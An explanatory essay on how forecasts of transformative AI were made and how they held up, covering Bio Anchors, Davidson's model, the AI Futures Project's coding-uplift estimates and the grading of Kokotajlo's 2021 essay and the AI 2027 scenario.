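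Cotra took her figure mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet. The amount halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time because researchers can work directly towards a score on a narrow test but can't do that for transformative AI. In the simplified calculation, a 16-month halving time gives 2043. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about seven of the fifteen lost years, and the other eight arise because the study's figure was too slow for frontier AI.

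Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and that estimates of algorithmic progress vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. In late 2022, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used about a hundred models instead of six and reported a doubling every nine months even for image recognition.

He thinks the rest of the report has held up very well. AI did improve mostly because companies built giant data centres, and Cotra came close on spending and on the price of chips. She left out the fact that companies would also train their models for longer. With all of this included, the recent figures he uses have physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year. The simplified calculation shows what happens when either rate, or both, changes:

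| Growth in physical compute | Algorithmic progress | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold a year | 30% a year | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 30% a year | 2037 |
| 1.9-fold a year | 200% a year | 2035 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 200% a year | 2031 |

The second row overstates Cotra's error on physical compute, since she expected a burst of spending before 2025. Even so, algorithms probably account for less of the overall error than Alexander suggests.

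*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much computation AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. An error in that estimate moves the date less than one might expect. If the requirement is ten times too high, the date is about two and a half years late at the slow rates in the table's top row and one year late at the fast rates in the bottom row. The lowest and highest of the six anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, or 34 years at the slow rates and 13 at the fast ones. At the fast rates, effective compute would have passed the lifetime anchor in 2025. Nothing like a second Industrial Revolution had happened by then, so that anchor was probably too low, but nobody has tested the other five yet.

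### Davidson's revision

In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to Cotra's model. As AI takes over some AI research, better algorithms and chips arrive sooner, and these produce AI that can take over more of the research. Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But the loop can't explain why progress since 2020 has been faster than Cotra forecast, because when he wrote, AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

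Davidson's model used the same slow growth rates. His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Ignoring the feedback loop, covering that gap would take ten years at 2.5-fold growth a year, and about four years at the 10.7-fold growth in the later figures.

John Crox published a report card on the model in 2025, using Epoch AI's data. Using the measured growth rates moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI researchers' tasks, and that guess on its own moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. A reader who accepts the data but not the guess can therefore accept the late 2034 date.

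### From coding speed to a date

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecast on the performance of current AI systems instead of the brain, which Cotra used. Its model first predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. Later stages cover AI that matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments, and then superintelligence.

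In the version that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, there are three ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. The one they trust most uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They offer a simple form of it in which the speed-up beyond normal, uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a steady pace:

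months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

All three numbers depend on judgement. For present uplift, a study by the evaluator METR found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Kokotajlo chose a figure between the two. The same surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. He chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The figure of 20 is also a judgement,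 and it is 32 in the full model.

Changing one input at a time shows which of these judgements matters:

| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |

The uplift needed is the hardest number to check, since no automated coder exists, but it hardly affects the date. The doubling time matters far more, and the main evidence for it is what employees of one AI company say about their own productivity. The estimated doubling time is unaffected if they exaggerate by the same proportion in every survey, but it is too short if they have exaggerated more each time.

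The group's original method extended the trend in time horizons. The trend comes from tests, but forecasters have to guess what time horizon an automated coder would need. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one after a new model impressed him. That removes only about 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or six months at the rate he then assumed. A bigger dispute is whether each doubling will come faster than the last. Lifland and colleagues concede that people disagree strongly about this and that different answers lead to vastly different dates.

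The third method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on an index of AI ability. Revenue is well measured, but the level that would correspond to an automated coder is another guess. Revenue also depends on things besides ability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. This should reassure a reader only a little, because he chose the inputs for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift numbers.

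The structure of a model can matter as much as its inputs. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this mostly to a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research, which changed the authors' views more than any new data had. Checking every number in the old model would not have revealed this problem with its structure.

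### Why FutureSearch got later dates

In early 2025, five forecasters from the company FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Lifland, then built adapted versions. The original models gave 2027 or 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, a system as good as a company's best engineer at any coding task, but much faster and cheaper. FutureSearch's median was 2032.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives three reasons for the gap. The forecasters expected research bottlenecks, companies focusing on profitable products instead of automating their own work, and government interference. These are mostly claims about what the original models had left out, so checking the inputs they did include could not have settled the disagreement.

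By April 2026 the FutureSearch forecaster who wrote the update thought all three obstacles were real, but he was less sure that they would slow things down much, and he moved his date to 2031. Part of the remaining gap may come from different assumptions rather than a disagreement. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out a government slowdown. Someone who expects one can accept the whole model and still give a later date.

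### When the reader can't find a flaw

Most readers can't judge whether algorithms improve by 30% or 200% a year, and an argument can look sound to them because they don't know enough to see its flaws. Suppose a layperson finds no flaw in 95% of sound arguments and in 80% of unsound ones. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which raises a 20% estimate that the argument is sound to 23%. For a specialist who finds no flaw in the same share of sound arguments but in only 30% of unsound ones, finding no flaw raises the estimate from 20% to 44%.

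Even careful reviewers can misjudge whether a forecast should move earlier or later. Trent Kannegieter studied Davidson's report closely, presented the results to Davidson, and published five independent arguments, all for later dates. Some of those arguments may be right, but the growth data collected since have moved the model's date earlier.

Carefully reasoned models also disagree with each other far more than one might expect. When Epoch AI compared several, their median dates ranged from 2052 for Bio Anchors to after 3000 for a model based on the number of insights AI still needs. A weighted average of the models gave 2089. Forecasts based on people's overall judgement gave medians between 2039 and 2059. Cotra's own estimate by then was 2040, twelve years earlier than the median from Bio Anchors, her model. If the late 2020s or 2030s turn out to be right, the judgement-based forecasts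 will have been closer than most of the models.

In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster describes a case on the other side. He had built a model that predicted human-level language models by 2030, did not quite believe it, and later decided that he should perhaps have trusted it over his intuition.

A date that depends on many inputs is also easy to get wrong. With six independent inputs, each with an 80% chance of being close enough, the chance that all six are is only 26%. Errors sometimes cancel, but a modeller can also make them cancel on purpose. Had Cotra started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have felt pressure to raise another input until the date looked respectable again.

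### Varying the inputs

People who judge forecasts by their reasoning reply that a reader doesn't have to find the flaw, only to vary each input, see which ones move the date, and ask what evidence supports them. In 2020 this would have led straight to algorithmic progress. Cotra warned that she had done "very little research" on it and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

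Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, ran this kind of test with forecasts from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters had predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model, and using their medians moves the model's date from 2050 to about 2090. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years. Most of the difference came from their expectations that spending would double every 8.4 years, rather than every two to two and a half as Cotra had assumed, and that the price of computation would fall more slowly.

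A reader who found 2090 more sensible than 2050 could now check an input behind the later date. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but somebody had already spent more than that by July 2023. The input that contributed most to the late date therefore started from too low a figure, and the reader could have known this years before any of the dates forecast for transformative AI.

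The test also showed that the superforecasters' own views depended little on the model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave only a 3.8% chance to a year of more than 15% economic growth by then. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts their numbers into a similar model, which estimates the computation needed from how AI improves with scale, without reference to the brain, and gets 53%. The different definitions explain some of the gap. The rest must come from doubts about the models themselves, which a reader would want to hear.

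Other inputs can also give an earlier date. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changes several of Cotra's numbers and finds that 2025 to 2040 is the most likely period. A model that can give 2035 or 2090 is not much use for predicting the date, but people who disagree about the date can use it to find which inputs they disagree about.

Varying an input only helps if the range is wide enough. The studies Cotra knew of in 2020 suggested that the computation needed halves every 13 to 36 months, which gives dates from 2041 to 2051 in the simplified calculation. Later measurements found a halving time of under eight months, shorter than any in the studies' range. A careful reader in 2020 would have picked out the right input and still expected too late a date, unless they had also allowed for the studies being wrong.

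One way to allow for this is to give each possible value a probability. Suppose a reader in 2020 thought there was a 25% chance that algorithms were improving by about 200% a year. They thought transformative AI before 2040 was 60% likely if so and 15% likely if not, which gave an overall estimate of 26%. Once good measurements confirmed the 200% rate, they would have moved to about 60%, regardless of who was making bold predictions that year. A startling forecast should change such a reader's estimate a lot if it includes a new measurement of an important input, but hardly at all if it only repeats the old inputs with more confidence.

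The four views disagree about the value of detail, what a range of dates shows, and whether a forecast is about what AI can do or what it will change. Sceptics tend to see each added detail as another way for the forecast to be wrong, while people who judge the reasoning need the detail to check it. If a forecaster's dates run from 2027 to 2070, someone who trusts panels may think the forecaster is being honest, but a sceptic may think the forecast is impossible to refute. People who take startling forecasts seriously point mostly to test scores and solved problems, and those who discount them can point to employment and economic growth, which AI has changed much less.

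## Whether a detailed forecast deserves more belief or less

Suppose one person predicts that AI will take over most AI research by 2028. Another predicts the same thing and adds what kind of program will do it, how much money the leading company will be making, and when China's government will respond. The longer forecast can't be more probable, because whenever it is true the shorter one is true as well. Many people still find the longer one more convincing, and they have a reason to, since someone who can explain how a thing would happen may understand it better than someone who can only name a year.

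A *scenario forecast* is a forecast written as a connected story of events. Suppose one makes 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, but the forecaster should still expect to get 18 right. With 100 such claims, the chance that all are true falls to about 0.003%, but the forecaster should expect to get 90 right. One mistake in a long scenario is therefore almost no evidence about how good the forecaster is.

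Most readers care about the conclusion more than the whole story. If the conclusion needs all 20 claims, it has the same 12% chance as the whole story. If it would still come true 40% of the time when at least one claim fails, its chance is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.4, or 47%. In *AI 2027*, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research enormously, and China steals the leading American model. Most of the technical story could go ahead without the theft, but it would stop without the coding agents. Doubts about the agents should therefore lower one's estimate of the conclusion much more than doubts about the theft.

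### How a story changes people's estimates

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often rate a claim with an added detail as more probable than the same claim without it. They described an outspoken woman called Linda who had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. When they asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

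Professional forecasters, too, can judge a detailed forecast more likely than a simpler one it contains. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Similarly, the analysts gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance by itself, but 0.36% when a dramatic rise in oil prices was included.

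None of the analysts contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of a question. The invasion provided a cause for the suspension, and people find an event easier to imagine when they can see what would cause it. In AI scenarios, each month's events cause the next month's, so an ending that would sound wild by itself seems to follow naturally.

The Poland experiment shows that at least one of the two averages was wrong, but not which one. The 0.47% may have been too high because the story was vivid, or the 0.14% may have been too low because the analysts who answered the shorter question never thought of Poland. If the 0.14% was too low for that reason, the longer question improved the estimate by mentioning a possible cause. A good AI scenario might similarly help readers who can't see how a startling outcome could come about.

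Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this effect in *Support Theory* (1994) and found that people judge an event more likely when they *unpack* it, meaning they consider the ways it could happen one by one. In one study, 120 Stanford students estimated how likely a random American death was to have various causes. Those who judged natural causes as a whole gave them 58%, while those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. The true share was about 92%, so unpacking made the estimate more accurate. For unnatural causes, it made the estimate less accurate, raising it from 32% to 53% when the true share was about 8%.

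For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, asked specialists to work through possible futures for countries, such as Canada breaking up or holding together. They raised their estimates for the futures they had imagined, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their estimates the most, perhaps because they could see how almost any story might come true. The exercise did not make the experts more accurate overall.

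A scenario writer can catch inflated totals by also writing out the dull futures and making all the probabilities add up to 100%. Readers can reduce the conjunction fallacy by counting cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey of men, and 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When they asked for a number out of 100 men instead, only 25% made this mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 possible futures, count how many reach superintelligence by 2028, and then count how many of those get there by the route in the story.

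### Why Kokotajlo writes scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, accepts that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims. He said this in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), when asked what he gains from a narrative that he couldn't get from the narrow numerical questions superforecasters answer. He sees the narrative as a complement to ordinary forecasting.

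Kokotajlo had used the method in August 2021 for *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote a history of 2023, and continued to 2026. He wanted to work forwards because that is the order in which things happen, whereas most storytellers pick an ending and arrange the events to reach it. He found this hard and had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted. Several times he kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything more plausible.

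Kokotajlo's main reason for writing out scenarios is that it can change the writer's mind. Someone may dismiss an outcome as crazy, write down the steps, and find that each one makes sense. Or they may believe in an outcome and then find plot holes they can't fix. Kokotajlo also thinks people misunderstand each other when they argue about abstractions such as "fast takeoff", and would understand each other better if each told the story they had in mind.

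Writing the story also led Kokotajlo to questions he would not otherwise have asked. Once millions of people in the story were talking to chatbots, he had to decide what the chatbots would say when asked whether they had feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny it, and that customers would then push for more interesting answers. The denials came first, as he expected, and some companies later moved away from them. Collier pointed out that Anthropic and xAI seemed to have acted from conviction rather than market pressure, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market.

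These mostly benefit the writer, since readers don't see the plot holes the writer fixed or the versions the writer abandoned. Writing everything down also doesn't reveal every hole. Kokotajlo expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, because companies already knew how to train programs to play games. He hadn't worked out that processing the images would cost a lot and bring in little revenue. He now says he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side.

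A detailed forecast gives readers more to check. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off in writing the scenario. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought it was still valuable to offer specific hypotheses, even when any particular one was unlikely. A prediction only that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 gives readers nothing to grade until then. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained dozens of checkable claims about the rest of that year.

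### How the 2021 essay turned out

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, published in early 2025, grades the essay's claims for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The published totals for Kokotajlo's claims were 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. Kokotajlo scored 67% if each partly correct claim counts as half. The State of AI Report, which predicts only one year ahead, scores 57% by the same rule. The comparison is rough because different people did the grading and some of Kokotajlo's claims were easy, such as the claim that "the hype is building" in 2022.

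The decline from 78% to 44% doesn't show that the detail made the forecast less accurate. The decline could have happened because each year's story builds on the last, so that a mistake about 2022 carries over into 2023, but forecasts without any story also get less accurate for later years.

Kokotajlo's most impressive claim was about 2025, which the table doesn't cover. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, he wrote that making models bigger would no longer be "cool" and that researchers would instead make them run longer before answering. OpenAI released its first model of this kind in late 2024. Kokotajlo reached this forecast by asking what people would do next with each technology. Once a model predicts text well, companies can train it to hold a conversation, then let it write notes to itself while working out an answer, and then have several copies check one another's work.

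He also wrote that AI assistants would finally work for serious economic tasks in 2026, which has happened, most clearly in programming. He correctly expected that by 2023 the leading models would earn back their training costs within about a year, and that by 2026 AI would have no visible effect on world economic growth.

Kokotajlo's worst misses were about chip factories and propaganda. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry would have had time to build "lots of new fabs". Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips that mattered for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI tend to underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo disagreed that this explained his errors in general, because he had not predicted robots or self-driving cars.

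The propaganda claims failed on a larger scale. In the essay, companies and governments use AI to steer people's opinions. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and American Christians have their own email, social network and payment system. Nothing like this has happened. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong, but also that AI propaganda might be as influential as he predicted without anybody realising it. A claim that could be true without anyone noticing shouldn't count as a correct prediction, and the split in the internet would have been easy to notice.

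Kokotajlo predicted some events too late. He put the US–China battle over chips in 2024, but the United States restricted exports in late 2022. He expected AI to match expert humans at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, in 2025. A program called Cicero was playing well by 2022, though against people who didn't know they were facing a machine. He therefore overstated his accuracy when he told Collier that he had been lucky in "nailing the exact years".

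The grades are fairly rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not review them all carefully or endorse them. The grader called Kokotajlo's claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 one of his most impressive. Collier counted it as a miss because companies trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Changing that grade would lower the 2024 share from 44% to 38%.

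Scott Alexander judged the forecast more favorably in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then withdrew the "all" and listed the chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. His post introduced *AI 2027*, which he helped write.

Suppose a forecaster with a good working model of AI would get 60% of claims like Kokotajlo's fully right, and one without would get 25%. If all 35 claims were independent, getting 19 fully right would give a likelihood ratio of about 700 in favour of the good model. But many of the claims tend to be right or wrong together, as Aschenbrenner's did. They could reduce to four predictions: that language models would keep improving and make money, that people would turn them into agents, that factories would end the chip shortage, and that AI propaganda would divide the internet. Kokotajlo got two of those right and two wrong, which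 gives a ratio of only 1.6.

The true figure is between four and 35 bets. Four is too few, since Kokotajlo could have been right about agents but wrong about models thinking for longer, and 35 is far too many. People talk about this essay partly because it did well, and that selection lowers the figure further. When Collier asked how much his record should count in favour of *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He thought the newer scenario was easier because it covers fewer years, but harder because it goes through more technological changes, including AI that keeps learning after training, entirely new designs, and an explosion in the speed of research.

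### How *AI 2027* is turning out

AI Futures Project has graded its own *AI 2027* forecast twice. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario.

The figure measures how fast events moved relative to the scenario, not the share of its claims that came true. For example, the leading AI company in the scenario reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after, so by this measure events moved at less than half the scenario's pace. The group estimated a pace for each of 15 predictions, averaged them within categories such as computing power and revenue, and then combined the categories. The result was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the kind of average.

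Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and it considers computing power a poor guide to what AI can do. That seems reasonable, but the group's judgement about categories moved the result about as much as the facts about any one category did.

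Some measures were well behind the scenario and others were ahead:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The time horizon forecast is harder to grade because the authors published a graph of its expected growth that contained an error. The real time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario. A reader could honestly report either that growth was about a third slower than forecast or that the forecast was almost exactly right.

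The measure furthest behind was how much AI speeds up AI research, and the scenario's ending depends on this speed-up. By the end of 2025, the group's estimate of it was about the same as the figure the group had originally assumed for April. Most of the shortfall arose because the group decided it had overestimated the starting point. This was a mistake about the present, which the group could have corrected in 2025 with better data.

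A pace is useful because it gives a new date. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the process would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. They had already presented the scenario as a fast one when they published it. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028.

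In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with a main figure of about 75%. At that pace, AI that could replace a company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the rise may come from changes in method, since the group dropped its predictions for mid-2025 test scores, which included the slow result on SWE-bench, and some predictions about computing power.

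The scenario's narrative matched events well at first. It describes AI agents in mid-2025 that are advertised as personal assistants, can order food, and have few regular users. ChatGPT agent, released that July, fits the description closely. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review from that autumn, put the world about a month behind the story. Because the claims reached only about four months ahead, a one-month delay means events were moving at about 80% of the predicted pace. The scenario's writers also acknowledge that some of their text was already true when they published it, such as a passage on how companies write down rules for a model's behaviour.

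The group considers the scenario's early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, very accurate. The next chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, looks wrong, because the group thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. AI companies are also less secure against criminals and insiders than the scenario's leading company is by then. These misses don't lower the 75% pace figure much, because it covers only quantities and leaves out events that never happened.

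Most of the accurate claims about 2025 are also weak evidence for the scenario's ending. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily for decades, with no sudden explosion, would also have predicted unreliable agents, rising revenue and better coding tools. Suppose a year like 2025 had a 60% chance under the views behind *AI 2027* and a 50% chance under the steadier view. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a 10% estimate for an explosion to about 12%.

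A measured speed-up in AI research would distinguish much better between the two views. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

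If METR is right, the most important quantity in the scenario went from furthest behind the forecast to ahead of it within a few months. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end, reality would not be ahead of the scenario. The November estimate is stronger evidence than all the accurate claims about 2025 agents, but much less certain than a test score or a revenue figure.

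### Which details to count

A reader can get more out of a detailed forecast by grading its claims one at a time. How much each claim should count depends on who would have got it right. Suppose two forecasters, one with a good working model of AI and one without, make three kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Chance of being right with a good model | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio if right | Likelihood ratio if wrong |
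|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| Surprising and specific | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Decoration | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Ten obvious claims that come true have a combined ratio of about 1.7, which makes them much weaker evidence than one surprising claim that comes true. A forecaster who makes two surprising claims and gets one wrong still has a ratio of 2.8. Kokotajlo's sentence about models that run longer should therefore count for more than most of the other claims in his essay combined.

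Decoration is any detail that a good model of AI doesn't help to predict. Kokotajlo mentioned in passing "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris lost, but the result of that election is no reason to think better or worse of his views on AI. Decoration still affects readers because it makes a story feel like a report of real events. They can cross it out before estimating how likely the rest is.

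The grader of the 2021 essay also tried to reward surprising claims, using a method from an earlier review of futurists by the research firm Arb. It multiplies a score for correctness, from 0 to 2, by a score for difficulty, from 1 to 5. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50 in Arb's review, although he was looking 36 years ahead on average. A wrong claim scores zero regardless of difficulty, so the method doesn't penalize forecasters more for getting obvious things wrong. The grader also judged difficulty in 2025, when it was hard to remember what had seemed unlikely in 2021. A better method would be to have other forecasters put a probability on each claim on the day the scenario comes out.

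Graders can also make their verdicts harder to distort by writing down in advance what evidence would change them. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for Leopold Aschenbrenner's main predictions, which it sorts into three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. If Kokotajlo had done the same for his 2021 forecast about propaganda, there would now be less room to argue over whether it came true unnoticed.

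These scores can't show whether detailed forecasts tend to be more accurate, because they cover only people who wrote detailed forecasts, and mostly famous ones. Kokotajlo saw part of this problem in 2021, when he challenged future critics of his essay to produce a story they had written that year with as much detail and fewer mistakes. He wrote his own for a workshop on such stories. It would be useful to grade every story from that workshop, including the forgotten ones, and compare their accuracy with that of short forecasts similar people made at the same time.

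An experiment would be more convincing. A panel's organisers could have a random half of its members write a scenario before answering the usual questions, and have the rest answer straight away. If the scenario writers had better Brier scores a year later, that would support Kokotajlo's view that writing out the steps improves a forecaster's judgement. Tetlock's results suggest that they would do worse, at least unless they also had to write a scenario in which little changes.

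## What a forecaster's spread of outcomes shows

Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* to be when its authors expected the events to happen. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median date for artificial general intelligence was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. A date given without explanation can be a forecaster's mode, their median, or an early date to which they give only a 10% chance, and it is of very little use to a listener who doesn't know which.

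### What "2027" meant

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said on Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, so he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

The mode, or single most likely outcome, can also be unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to show what they thought was most probable on the big questions, but then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, they gave the story's AI one particular set of goals that they thought had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Similarly, a forecaster's most likely year may have only a 15% chance if dozens of other years share the rest.

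The group's forecasts from August 2026 show how much a single year can hide. They concern the automated coder, the AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
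| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Interpolating between Lifland's dates gives roughly a one in five chance of that. Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed on the date by which it had a 10% chance of arriving, but their dates for a 90% chance were almost 20 years apart. Despite these differences, all three would have said it could happen in 2027.

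People can also arrive at a "most likely" date in more than one way, which causes confusion. In a discussion headed *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors said that AI 2027 was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes. A commenter replied that the authors seemed to find the mode by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and that this gives dates that are too early.

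The commenter is right if delays tend to add more time than lucky breaks save. Suppose a forecast needs four steps in a row, and each step has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will finish the story in four years, which has only a 6% chance of happening. The most likely total is eight years, and the median is seven. A scenario written this way can finish far too early even if every step looks sensible.

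### "Pushed back"

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. A typical headline was TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), and the line beneath it gave the new date as 2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, reported that he had "rolled back his timeline".

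In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected to articles that misrepresented its forecasts. Some implied that it had been confident about 2027. Several compared its old mode with a new median, or with the output of its new model. They also treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's numbers by default. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

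The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. His median for AGI had gone from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Starting from the scenario's 2027 makes the delay look a year longer. One reader of the group's December post saw a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and commented on the AI Futures Project blog that he trusted the group somewhat less as a result.

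The group's headlines can mislead in the same way. The title of its November 2026 update says the intelligence explosion will apparently happen "in 2027 After All". The text is much less definite, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Companies also give dates without probabilities. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of Anthropic's statements about early 2027, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, but others don't. Without a clear probability, nobody can score Anthropic's forecast. If the date passes without AGI, a forecaster who had said 90% would have a Brier score of 0.81, while one who had said 30% would have a score of 0.09.

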